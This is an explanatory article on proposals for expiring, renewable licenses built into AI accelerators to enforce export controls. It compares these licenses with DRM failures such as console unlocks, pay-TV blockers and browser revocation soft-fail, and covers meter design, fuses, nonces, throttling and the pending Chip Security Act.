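# Expiring licenses on AI chips and the record of permanent DRM unlocks

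## What expiring chip licenses are and why they are compared with DRM

An expiring license is a signed message that lets a chip do a limited amount of work or run for a limited time. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until its holder loads a new one. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed building this requirement into the specialized processors that train and run large AI models. Their main purpose is export control. The United States restricts sales of the most capable AI chips to China, but a regulator has little control over a chip after it leaves the seller. A governed accelerator is a chip with a built-in mechanism that restricts its use under rules set by someone other than its holder. An expiring license is one way to govern such a chip.

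Expiring chip licenses resemble digital rights management (DRM), the techniques that film studios, game publishers and device makers use to limit what customers do with things they have already paid for. DRM has a poor reputation, much of it deserved. Often one person permanently unlocked a product by finding one flaw or leaking one key. Supporters of expiring licenses reply that these differ from most DRM because the permission runs out.

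Suppose a smuggler moves a thousand AI chips with expiring licenses into a data center where export law prohibits them. The chips arrive with thirty days of full-speed work left on their licenses. They run normally for thirty days and then stop, because the license issuer has lost track of them and signs no more licenses for them. The license issuer is the regulator, company or group that decides on renewals and signs licenses. Now suppose a hobbyist finds an error in a game console's startup code and posts it online. Anyone who owns that model can then run copied games on it. The maker can fix the error in consoles it has yet to build, but those already sold stay open for as long as the hardware lasts. A break like this, which keeps a device or work open with no further effort, is called a one-time unlock.

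Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that restricted chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, were still being smuggled into China, and that the company says it cannot track its products after sale. Prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained such chips.

### How a console decides what to run

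Most of the vocabulary comes from consumer devices, and one imaginary game console can illustrate all of it. Its owner rents a game for thirty days at a time.

The console runs firmware, low-level software that the maker stores in the device and that starts before any game does. The maker wants the console to run only the maker's own firmware, so it attaches a digital signature to each version. The signature is a short string computed from the firmware file and a signing key, a number that the maker keeps secret. The maker stores a matching number, the verification key, in every console. A second computation uses this key to check the signature against the file, and the check fails if even one character of the firmware has been changed.

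The verification key can confirm signatures but cannot make them, so it does not need to be secret. But if an owner overwrites it with a key of their own, the console will accept whatever they sign. Designers therefore like to put the verification key in memory that cannot be changed after manufacture.

When the owner turns on a game console, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It checks the signature on the firmware and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware then checks the game in the same way. This chain of checks is called secure boot, and it depends on the first program, because nothing runs earlier that could check it. Nobody can rewrite that program after manufacture, so an attacker cannot tamper with it, but the maker also cannot fix a mistake in it.

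Suppose version 1 of the firmware has a flaw that lets people run copied games, and the maker fixes it in version 2. An owner who wants the flaw back can reinstall version 1, and it will pass the signature check because a signature shows who issued a file, not whether the issuer still wants anyone to use it. Rollback protection prevents this with a one-way counter. Installing version 2 moves the counter to 2, and the start-up program then rejects any lower version. The counter has to survive a power cut and resist resetting, so makers often build it from fuses, tiny links in the chip that a pulse of current can permanently blow. Each blown fuse raises the minimum version by one.

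The counter moves only when the owner installs version 2, so someone who keeps the console offline on version 1 also keeps the flaw.

The rental has a similar weak point. Each month the game company sends a signed message permitting console 4471 to run the game for thirty days. The owner can save a copy of the message and load it again after the thirty days are up. The signature is still valid, so if the console starts a new count whenever it receives a valid message, the owner can keep playing indefinitely after paying for one month. Reusing an old valid message this way is called a replay.

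The usual defense is a nonce, a number used once. Before each renewal the console picks a random number, say 80315, and sends it along with the request. The company signs a message that includes 80315, and the console accepts only a message with the number it has just picked. Next month the number is different and the saved copy is worthless. (The console must also count the thirty days somewhere the owner cannot reset, or the nonce is wasted effort.)

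Ordinary computer security also uses all of these parts. A bank, for example, wants secure boot on its own servers. The console is a case of DRM because the parts work against its owner, who has physical possession of the machine, can open it, and has unlimited time to work on it.

### The proposals of January 2024

Two research institutes proposed chip licenses in the same month. One was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless the chip's firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip had a current operating license. The license would be a "periodically renewed license key" from the manufacturer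 or a regulator, which the report compared to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software.

In the comparison with a game console, the chip's own computing corresponds to the rented game. A chip's allowance is the work or time left on the licenses it has accepted. Renewal means obtaining and loading the next license before the allowance runs out. The license check is the circuit or code that verifies a license and stops or slows the chip if it doesn't have a valid one.

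CNAS pointed out that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia sell chips with many of the features that expiring licenses need, and that some commercial hardware already runs on operating licenses. But commercial versions of these features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand. CNAS distinguished settings where chip holders mostly cooperate from those where they cheat covertly or openly. It recommended starting in stages: first a firmware update that puts an early license on some exported chips, then hardware on which tampering leaves a permanent trace, then hardware that resists tampering outright. It also suggested a public prize for finding holes in the security features of existing AI chips, which is a sensible step before relying on them.

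The other proposal came from Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI, reports that they noted that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for the operations it performs. Designers could add logic that caps those counters at a maximum set in a license. Ansari considers this the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined opponent, because the existing counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

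The comparison with DRM followed within three months, in April 2024, when the security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) reviewed both proposals and called the approach "conceptually very similar in its design, enforcement mechanisms, and implementation" to DRM. He meant this as a criticism, but he noted that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that CNAS had cited as a success, has largely held up in recent years. He objected that escaping export controls is worth far more than jailbreaking an iPhone, so attackers will spend far more on it than hobbyists spend on a phone, and designers should assume that they will find and use any flaw. He also thought the scheme would have lasting value only if the cost of an attack grew with the number of chips.

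DRM provides a long and useful record of how such mechanisms fail, but most of it comes from amateurs and small pirate businesses attacking cheap devices. A state with a warehouse full of AI chips could do more. If anything, then, a chip designer should give more weight to the mechanisms hobbyists broke than to the ones that withstood them.

### What renewal is supposed to change

The argument for expiring licenses is that an attacker must repeat the break each time the license needs renewal. If each break takes effort C and yields one license lasting P months, using the chip for T months takes T/P breaks and a total effort of C × T/P. A permanent unlock takes only C, however large T is. With one-month licenses and a chip that stays useful for three years, the attacker needs 36 breaks, where the console needed one. The total effort could be much lower than the formula gives, since the second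 break is usually easier than the first, or higher if the license issuer repairs the flaw between breaks and the attacker has to find another.

There is also reason to expect expiring licenses to work better on chips than DRM has on films. Once someone has decrypted a film, the copy can be played forever without anyone's permission. A chip is valuable for the work it will do in the future, which the license issuer can still withhold by not renewing the license.

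Renewal would also help with owners who keep old, flawed firmware. The issuer can require the latest firmware before renewing a chip's license, whereas a console that works without contacting its maker can stay offline with its flaw for years. CNAS listed this among the benefits of its security module, because users must install the repaired version when someone finds a vulnerability.

This arithmetic assumes that each break yields only one license. If the attacker disables the license check, the chip keeps running after the deadline without a license. The attacker then pays C only once, as with the console, and never needs the new firmware. The value of a deadline therefore depends on whether most of the breaks people find would stop working when it passes. Some consumer systems, such as pay television, have long required renewal, so their history is better evidence on this question than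 the history of consoles that never needed renewal.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

The engineering is at an early stage. Ansari rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" or speculative. He discusses off-switches that check licenses and count down an allowance under on-chip metering, which he rates "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks working prototypes. He cites an estimate by the CNAS researchers that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the chips were in use. A company that began today would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

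Ansari also argues that designers should aim for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That seems right for a treaty with inspectors, but tamper evidence helps much less with smuggled chips, which inspectors are unlikely to see.

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips after sale and to prevent them from starting up without a proper license. According to the same report, preventing startup would be technologically more complex. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, addresses tracking. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version would require exported chips to have, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether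 the product has been illegally diverted".

Under the bill, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. On-site audits would count, and so would location checks by ping, in which a server times how long a chip takes to answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,500 kilometers. If a check fails to rule out diversion, the bill requires a report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but the chip keeps running. Under an expiring license, the chip stops unless someone authorizes it to continue.

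The bill's drafters seem to have deliberately avoided shut-offs. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a draft that avoids any suggestion of mandatory kill switches, bars features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves performance throttling to a later study. If that due-process language became law, it might hinder expiring licenses, because refusing a renewal disables the chip. However, the committee version that Rehman quotes lets the Commerce Department require "enhanced" mechanisms after an assessment, on deadlines totaling about four years, and these could conceivably include expiring licenses.

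The act's passage this year depends on the annual defense authorization bill. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a set of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The package was not yet final, and committee members were still pressing to include those measures.

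Supporters and critics of the act disagree about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes a later interview in which Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said tracking was feasible in technical discussions, though never in writing. This is Foster's recollection of private discussions, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The position he describes may not be new, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that favors the act, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

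Nvidia has taken some steps on its own. It announced new compliance programs on November 30, the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions from Congress about how the company's advanced chips had ended up in China, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). Nvidia will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Like the act, the tool is meant to establish where a chip is. It already covers more than 100,000 data center processors.

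Newsroom America reports that Foster also plans a stricter bill in the new year, which would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips and verification before a chip could connect. If a chip checked its license once and then kept it, a smuggler would be in much the same position as the console's owner, so much will depend on whether the bill makes the licenses expire.

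## How a chip license is issued, used up and renewed

A license can expire only if the chip measures how much of it has been used and stops or slows down when it runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides a licensing scheme into a license, a meter and a throttle, following the RAND report. The license states how much work the chip may do, the meter counts that work as the chip does it, and the throttle, which is part of the license check, halts or slows the chip when the count reaches the limit.

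### What the meter counts

What a license rations depends on what the chip meters. Running time and energy measure how much a chip is used, whatever the purpose. A count of arithmetic operations is a more specific measure of AI use, since most of the computation in AI models is multiplying large tables of numbers. Traffic over the links between chips rises when many chips work on one model, so a license could ration that traffic without restricting what the owner of a single chip does with it. A throttle can be equally selective. For example, it might reduce memory transfers without affecting the chip's other functions.

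The debugging counters already on AI chips track many of these things, but the user can reset them. A license needs a meter that the user cannot alter and that resets only on permitted occasions, such as a renewal. O'Gara and colleagues call this a secure meter.

The simplest thing to count is the clock cycle. A chip works in step with an electrical pulse that repeats more than a billion times a second, and each pulse is one cycle. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose cycles because they track running time closely, which makes them easy to write rules about, and because every AI chip can count them. Many chips also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with any one of them. However, a cycle count doesn't measure what the chip is doing, so a chip that spends half its time waiting for data uses up its license as fast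 as one that is busy throughout.

### A license that firmware can check

Petrie kept his 2024 design minimal. He wanted it only to switch a chip on or off, and he wanted a manufacturer to be able to ship it within a year, ideally as a firmware update to chips already sold. His example license is a small file with three entries: an allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the device ID of the one chip that may use it, and a license ID that increases with each new license for that chip. The issuer signs the whole file.

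At 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the chip would use up a license for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. At half that speed the license would last twice as long, but the chip would do the same amount of work.

If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, one license covers about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A run of that size would use up about 42,500 licenses, or a little over four for each chip in a cluster of 10,000. If the issuer stopped renewing after each chip's first license and the owner had no others stored, the run would end less than a quarter of the way through.

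To get a license, the owner reads the device IDs off the chips and sends them to the issuer. Petrie thinks email or a web form would do, and the application could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. He would rather the manufacturer did not decide who gets a license, because refusing customers is bad publicity, but its servers could distribute the licenses once the issuer has signed them. The license file needs no protection in transit because it works on only one chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for delivery over a network or on physical media, and physical media would suit a data center with no internet connection.

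The issuer can also attach conditions to a license. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the issuer compares snapshots of a chip's memory with the activity the chip's owner has declared, and renews the license only if they match.

On the chip, secure boot runs first, as it does in a game console. The firmware then looks for a license in memory that keeps its contents without power, and makes four checks:

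1. The device ID in the license has to match the chip's own. Otherwise one license could run thousands of chips.
2. The license ID has to be higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The number of cycles has to be sensible. A negative number, for instance, fails.
4. The signature has to be valid under the issuer's verification key.

That verification key is part of the firmware file, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from alteration. The scheme therefore depends on two signing keys, the issuer's for licenses and the manufacturer's for firmware. Anyone who stole either one could get around the scheme.

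If the license passes, the firmware records its ID as used and only then adds the cycles to the chip's allowance, so that a power cut between the two steps makes the owner lose the license rather than letting them use it twice. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error, and the chip does no computation until the owner loads one. Petrie would let the chip store several licenses at once so that lawful users rarely notice the change from one to the next.

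Chips already in use came with firmware that has no license check. Their owners have to install the new version and advance the rollback counter, or the old version will still start. Petrie suggests that owners prove they have done both by attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own state with a key unique to that chip. Governments might compel the update. Failing that, they could make it a condition for favorable treatment in future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty.

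Petrie estimated that a rough proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, though these estimates remain untested. He thought the work was probably easier than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because licensing does not require the chip to distinguish one kind of work from another. Nvidia's documentation lists secure boot and rollback protection as features of the H100, and these are most of what the design requires.

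### How many licenses a chip can remember

The record of used licenses is the least convenient part of the design. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, an owner could mount a replay attack by copying the memory before loading a license, using the license up, and then writing the old copy back, making the license look unused. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

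Petrie proposes counting licenses with the same kind of fuses that count firmware versions. A blown fuse can't be restored, so nobody can lower the count. The count has to be unary, with one fuse for each license. Binary counting would need far fewer fuses, but it sometimes requires changing a one back to a zero, as in the step from 01 to 10, which is impossible with fuses.

A chip already on the market has only the fuses its designers gave it. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds might be spare, and Nvidia has not said how many the H100 has. The following figures assume a chip runs continuously for five years at 1.7 gigahertz.

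| Spare fuses | Average time each license must cover | Allowance per license |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 8.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles |
| 300 | 6 days | 0.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles |

A chip with 100 spare fuses can accept a new license about once every 18 days for about five years. Petrie's example license lasts 6.8 days, so renewing it over the same period would take nearly 270 fuses.

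In Petrie's design, the remaining allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so after an outage two days into the example license, the other 4.8 days are lost. The chip then needs a new license to start again, which uses up another fuse. An owner who restarts a chip every week would go through 100 fuses in under two years. After that, the chip could not record another license and would stop working, even for a lawful owner. An issuer can prevent this only by making each license last longer, which gives up some of the control that frequent renewal was supposed to provide.

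A chip designed for licensing could keep its usage count through a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that is held in fast memory and copied to flash when the power fails, with a capacitor storing enough charge to power the circuit during the copy. Without the capacitor, the chip could save the count about once an hour and round the usage up whenever it restarts. Without rounding, an owner could cut the power just before each save and leave that hour uncounted. Saving more often is difficult because flash is slow to write and wears out. The flash must also be writable only by the licensing circuit, and existing chips may not have such memory.

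Petrie offers another option for chips without suitable memory. At every start, the chip generates a nonce, the owner forwards it to the issuer, and the chip accepts only a license issued for that nonce. The chip therefore does not need to keep a record of old licenses. The issuer's server could immediately sign licenses for chips it has already approved. However, the chip cannot start without a new license from the issuer, whereas the original design lets an owner load licenses weeks ahead.

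### Thousands of checks on one chip

The firmware design has a single license check, and anyone who gets past it controls the chip. A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), proposes putting thousands of independent checks into the silicon of future chips. Each check sits in a "security block", a small circuit that also does a minor but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending a data packet left or right depending on whether its address begins with 0 or 1. A block without an allowance stops doing its job, and if enough blocks stop, the chip's results are worthless. To use the chip without licenses, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

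Each block generates a nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the issuer. The issuer signs an answer to each nonce. Each block independently checks the signature on its answer and, if it is valid, adds the licensed amount to its allowance. The block then subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs. Someone who interferes with the messages can delay a renewal but cannot forge one, because a block accepts only a correctly signed answer to the nonce it has just generated. The equipment between the block and the issuer therefore does not have to be trustworthy.

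Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The argument for expiring licenses began with a case in which a thousand smuggled chips arrived with thirty days of work left. Under this design, they would arrive with no allowance, because chips have to be unplugged for shipping, and they would need the issuer's help to do anything.

The nonces are 128 bits long, so a block is very unlikely to generate one by chance that the issuer has answered before. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, two licenses per block per day, and five years of operation, which gives 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> past licenses (his footnote has ten times as many, apparently by mistake). There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. Even with a billion attempts a second for a year, the chance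 of a match would be below one in a billion. These estimates assume that the nonces are random, and Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker manages to bias one.

The same figures imply that the issuer would sign two billion answers a day, or about 23,000 a second, so people could not decide most renewals chip by chip. Someone would decide which owners are in good standing, and a server would sign the answers for their chips.

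The extra circuitry would equal about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Most of each block checks signatures, and existing compact circuits do this with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is under 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors.

That figure covers only area. Petrie concedes that fitting thousands of extra circuits among the existing ones would complicate the chip's layout. The leading chip designers would also have to want to do it. Each renewal also sends data out of the chip. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which is enough for several hundred blocks at 16 bytes per nonce. With 10,000 blocks it would be 160 kilobytes. A network can easily carry that much, but operators of isolated data centers might worry that other data could leave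 by the same route.

A rival design puts the license check in a separate guarantee processor, which would sit inside a tamper-detecting enclosure and monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report on this approach, argues that the design would be most useful if it could be deployed by 2027, a date that now looks optimistic. Ansari considers a single enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures for how much the design would slow communication to and from the chip.

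The two approaches could presumably be combined, but they rest on different assumptions about the attacker. The enclosure relies on nobody being able to open a box unnoticed, while the blocks rely on it being impractical to alter thousands of tiny circuits on every chip, even for an attacker who can alter one. The blocks are more interesting for the question of one-time unlocks because they are meant to make the work of breaking the scheme grow with the number of chips, which was Rohlf's condition for such a scheme to have lasting value.

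### Licenses without random numbers or cryptography

Petrie would mix several kinds of security block on the same chip, so that a flaw in one kind would not open the others.

One variant avoids random numbers because it is hard to prove that a random number generator is sound. Its nonce is the block's ID followed by a count of the licenses the block has used. The block writes one antifuse per license so that the count survives a power cut. An antifuse, the reverse of a fuse, starts as a gap that a high voltage permanently closes. Daily licenses for five years require a little over 1,800 antifuses, which Petrie rounds to 2,000. Ten thousand such blocks would have 20 million one-way bits in total, compared with perhaps a hundred in the firmware design. Fuses are therefore scarce only when retrofitting old chips, since designers can put as many in a new chip as they are willing to pay for.

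Another variant replaces public-key signatures, which a future quantum computer might be able to forge, with a secret key shared by the block and the issuer. This puts a secret worth stealing on the chip, so Petrie would give each block a different key. Extracting one would then not unlock the other blocks.

One variant uses no cryptography. Before the block leaves a trusted facility, someone writes 10,000 random bits into its antifuses and gives the issuer a copy. At each renewal the block selects 50 positions at random, and the license is the 50 bits stored there. Someone who has never seen a license has to guess all 50, and trying all 2<sup>50</sup> possibilities at one guess a second would take more than 35 million years.

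But the owner learns 50 of the secret bits from every license, even through lawful use. Petrie assumes monthly licenses and allows for about 100 over five years, since each restart requires an extra one. By then the licenses have revealed up to 5,000 bits, half of the secret. An owner who kept them all would on average know 25 of the 50 bits in the next license and have to guess the other 25. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> possibilities at one per second would take about a year.

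Petrie's figure may overstate how secure the licenses are at the end of the five years. He treats the number of unknown bits as always 25, but it varies from one renewal to the next, and the cases with few unknown bits greatly raise the owner's average chance of success. Suppose the block picks new positions after each wrong answer. The owner has an even chance of knowing each bit and, if not, an even chance of guessing it, so the chance of getting each bit right is three-quarters. The chance of getting all 50 right is then (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one attempt a second, success would take about three weeks on average, which is less than the month of use that the license would allow.

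A little more storage would fix this. With 20,000 stored bits instead of 10,000, the same licenses would reveal only a quarter of the secret, and the average wait would be about 500 years. Petrie also intends these blocks only as a supplement to the main design. Still, a scheme of this kind allows only a limited number of renewals, so its designers have to know in advance how long the chip will stay in service and how often it will restart.

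### Expiry by use and expiry by date

Petrie's licenses are used up as the chip runs. Unlike a passport or a rental period, they do not run out on a set date, so an idle chip does not use up its license.

If a chip has ten of Petrie's example licenses in its memory and its owner leaves it on a shelf for three years, none of the licenses lapses. When the owner plugs the chip in again, it will run for 68 days without further permission, even if the issuer blacklisted it long ago. Licenses with fixed end dates would have expired after the first few weeks.

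To enforce an expiry date, the chip needs a trustworthy way to tell the time. Ordinary computers get the date from a network or from a clock that the user can set, and the chip's owner controls both. O'Gara and colleagues therefore discuss building real-time clocks into the chip, which keep calendar time rather than just counting from the last restart. Such a clock has to stay accurate through temperature changes, including deliberate ones, and resist interference through the power supply.

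The clock also has to keep running while the chip is switched off, in transit or in storage, so it needs a battery. If the chip keeps working without knowing the date when the battery dies, an owner can remove the battery to escape the deadline. If the chip treats a dead battery as tampering and disables itself, a customer who leaves a spare chip in a warehouse too long may lose it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest layers of batteries, in which smaller ones inside the protected enclosure allow time to service the larger ones outside before any drastic response begins. This seems workable, but it gives the device an extra part that can fail and that it otherwise wouldn't need.

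A cheaper way to approximate a deadline, without a calendar, is to combine three rules. The meter counts clock cycles, so the allowance runs down whenever the chip has power, even when idle. The allowance is erased when the power goes off, so the owner cannot save it by shutting the chip down. The chip accepts only licenses that answer a nonce generated since it last started, so the owner cannot stockpile future licenses. An owner could still stretch the time by slowing the clock, but would get no extra work out of the chip. Petrie's security blocks meet only some of these conditions. They count operations rather than cycles, so a chip that stays powered but idle keeps its allowance.

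Some proposals combine a computing budget with a time limit. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) design a system in which the people affected by an AI agent regularly decide whether it may keep operating, by contributing for or against it. If the decision is favorable, the issuer signs a license that names the model, a computing budget and a time window. The device halts as soon as the budget runs out or the window closes. The budget limits how much the agent can do before the next decision, and the window prevents its operator from using leftover budget in a period that nobody has approved.

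Chandra and colleagues also insist on separating the slow process of issuing licenses from the fast process of enforcing them. The chip must check the license immediately, using only what it contains, and no individual computation should have to wait for a message from the issuer. Petrie's designs work the same way. A governed accelerator can run between renewals with no connection to anyone.

### Halting the chip or slowing it down

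In both of Petrie's designs, an unlicensed chip does no useful computation. Under RAND's milder scheme, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose license has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial system in which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor they already have.

For large-scale AI, slowing an expired chip to 1% speed has nearly the same effect as halting it. A training run that should take 30 days would take more than eight years. A smuggler with 10,000 expired chips would have at best the computing power of 100 licensed ones, and would still have to pay to power and cool a much larger installation. That much computing power may be enough to run a modest model for a few users, so a regulator worried about any use at all would prefer a halt.

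The slow mode does less harm to lawful owners than a full halt. If an error at the issuer delays a renewal, an engineer can still log in, run diagnostics and perhaps save work in progress. With a full halt, designers must keep the part of the chip that requests and checks licenses running, or the owner could never load the next license.

Slowing a chip reliably is difficult. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for a way to slow an AI system that might be misbehaving without shutting down the whole chip, which would also stop harmless work. They simulated an older Nvidia data center chip, the A100, and restricted its resources one at a time. Cutting a resource to one eighth, or making a delay eight times as long, usually reduced performance by much less than RAND's 99%.

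The effect also depended on whether the language model was reading the user's text (prefill) or producing its answer piece by piece (decoding). Shrinking the L2 cache, a large on-chip memory, reduced prefill performance by up to 80% and hardly affected decoding. Making the cache slower to respond reduced decoding performance by 80% and hardly affected prefill. The largest single effect came from slowing the clock of the chip's internal network, which reduced prefill performance by 87%. That left prefill at 13% of normal speed, while RAND's scheme allows only 1%.

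Ma and Forzani found that most pairs of restrictions overlapped, so the second reduced performance by less than it would have if the two worked independently, although a few pairs reinforced each other. If restrictions that each leave 20% of performance worked independently, two together would leave 4%, and three would leave less than 1%.

None of this rules out 1%. Ma and Forzani were looking for selective controls that would spare other programs, and they did not test cuts deeper than one eighth. A license issuer has no reason to spare other programs. The simplest throttle would probably let the chip compute for one millisecond in every hundred, which would slow all work equally.

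Ma and Forzani's controls need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. Performance settles at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, which at 1.7 gigahertz is less than a twentieth of a millisecond. But they assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip. A smuggler with many expired chips would have a strong reason to try, and a single switch that sets the speed of the whole chip would be an obvious target. Petrie's blocks avoid the need for such a switch because each one stops its own small piece of the work.

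## Why a license that lapses is harder to block than an order to shut down

A designer could instead give the chip a plain off switch, so that it runs without a license until it receives a signed order to stop. This is much simpler than metering, and lawful owners would never notice it. The signature ensures that only the issuer can stop the chip. But a smuggler can keep the order from arriving, because the smuggler controls the building, the network equipment and the cables.

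A chip that runs until it is ordered to shut down is on by default, so a smuggler who cuts its cable can use it for as long as the hardware lasts. A chip with an expiring license is off by default, because it needs renewals to keep running. Cutting its cable blocks those renewals, and the chip halts when its allowance runs out.

Petrie gives this as the reason for his design. He calls each of his security blocks a "deadman's switch", a term for controls such as the handle a train driver must hold to keep the train from braking. He argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that sit in unknown places, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. With a license, the holder has to come to the issuer, say which chip needs renewing, and answer any questions the issuer asks, so the issuer doesn't have to find the chip.

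Default-on controls, which let a product run until it is ordered to stop, are still common, partly because contacting the few customers who should stop takes less work than contacting the many who may continue.

### Television cards that never got the message

Pay-television operators made this choice in the late 1980s, with systems such as Videocrypt. Anderson (2020) explains in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that the operator broadcast the same scrambled picture to everyone. Each subscriber had a smartcard that used control messages sent with the picture to compute a new descrambling key for the set-top box about every half second. Some control messages were for one card only, such as an order to stop working because the subscriber had not paid.

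The operator could instead have regularly sent every paid-up card permission to keep working. But the signal could carry only about ten control messages a second, and Anderson estimates that sending one to each of five million subscribers would have taken over a week. (Exactly ten a second would take just under six days, so he may be allowing for other traffic.) Operators therefore relied mostly on orders to stop.

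Hobbyists responded with "blockers", programs that stopped any message addressed to their own card from reaching it. A viewer could then cancel the subscription and keep watching. The card still needed the general control messages to compute its keys, so viewers couldn't simply cut it off from the signal. Instead, the blocker used the address on each message to decide which ones to drop. So a chip designer gains little by sending shutdown orders over a connection that the holder needs for something else, if the holder can identify and drop those orders.

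Blockers probably cost the operators little money, and forged cards were a much bigger commercial problem. Using a blocker required equipment to connect a PC to the set-top box, which few viewers were willing to buy or build. But the owner of a warehouse full of smuggled AI chips could easily afford equivalent equipment.

The shortage of bandwidth that pushed television toward default-on control hardly matters for chips. In television, monthly permissions would have used a fifth or more of the operator's control messages, and daily ones would not have fit. Petrie's example of a million chips needs about 23,000 signed answers a second. That is more than two thousand times what the television signal could carry, but ordinary servers and network connections can handle it.

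### Browsers that carried on without an answer

Web browsers had a two-way connection, so they could check whether a permission was still valid. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Every certificate has an expiry date, but if someone steals the bank's secret key, the authority needs to revoke the certificate, or cancel it early. Browsers used to check for revocation by contacting the authority's server during the connection.

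When the server did not reply, a browser could either refuse the connection (hard-fail) or accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail). The major browsers all chose soft-fail. Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained why in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Connections fail at random. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, and that page may itself have a certificate the browser needs to check. And if browsers refused to connect whenever an authority's server did not reply, anyone who knocked out that server could take down many websites with it.

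But soft-fail made the check useless against the attackers it was supposed to stop. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to the bank, and anyone who can do that can usually block the query to the authority too. One of Langley's examples was a government that controls the cables into and out of a country. He had compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in an earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012).

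Chrome moved to a list of important revocations that Google sends to every copy of the browser. An attacker can block the list too, but must keep blocking it from the moment of revocation, whereas a query needs to be blocked only during the attack. This is a real improvement for a laptop that moves between networks, but it would add almost nothing for a chip in a smuggler's data center, where the smuggler always controls the connection.

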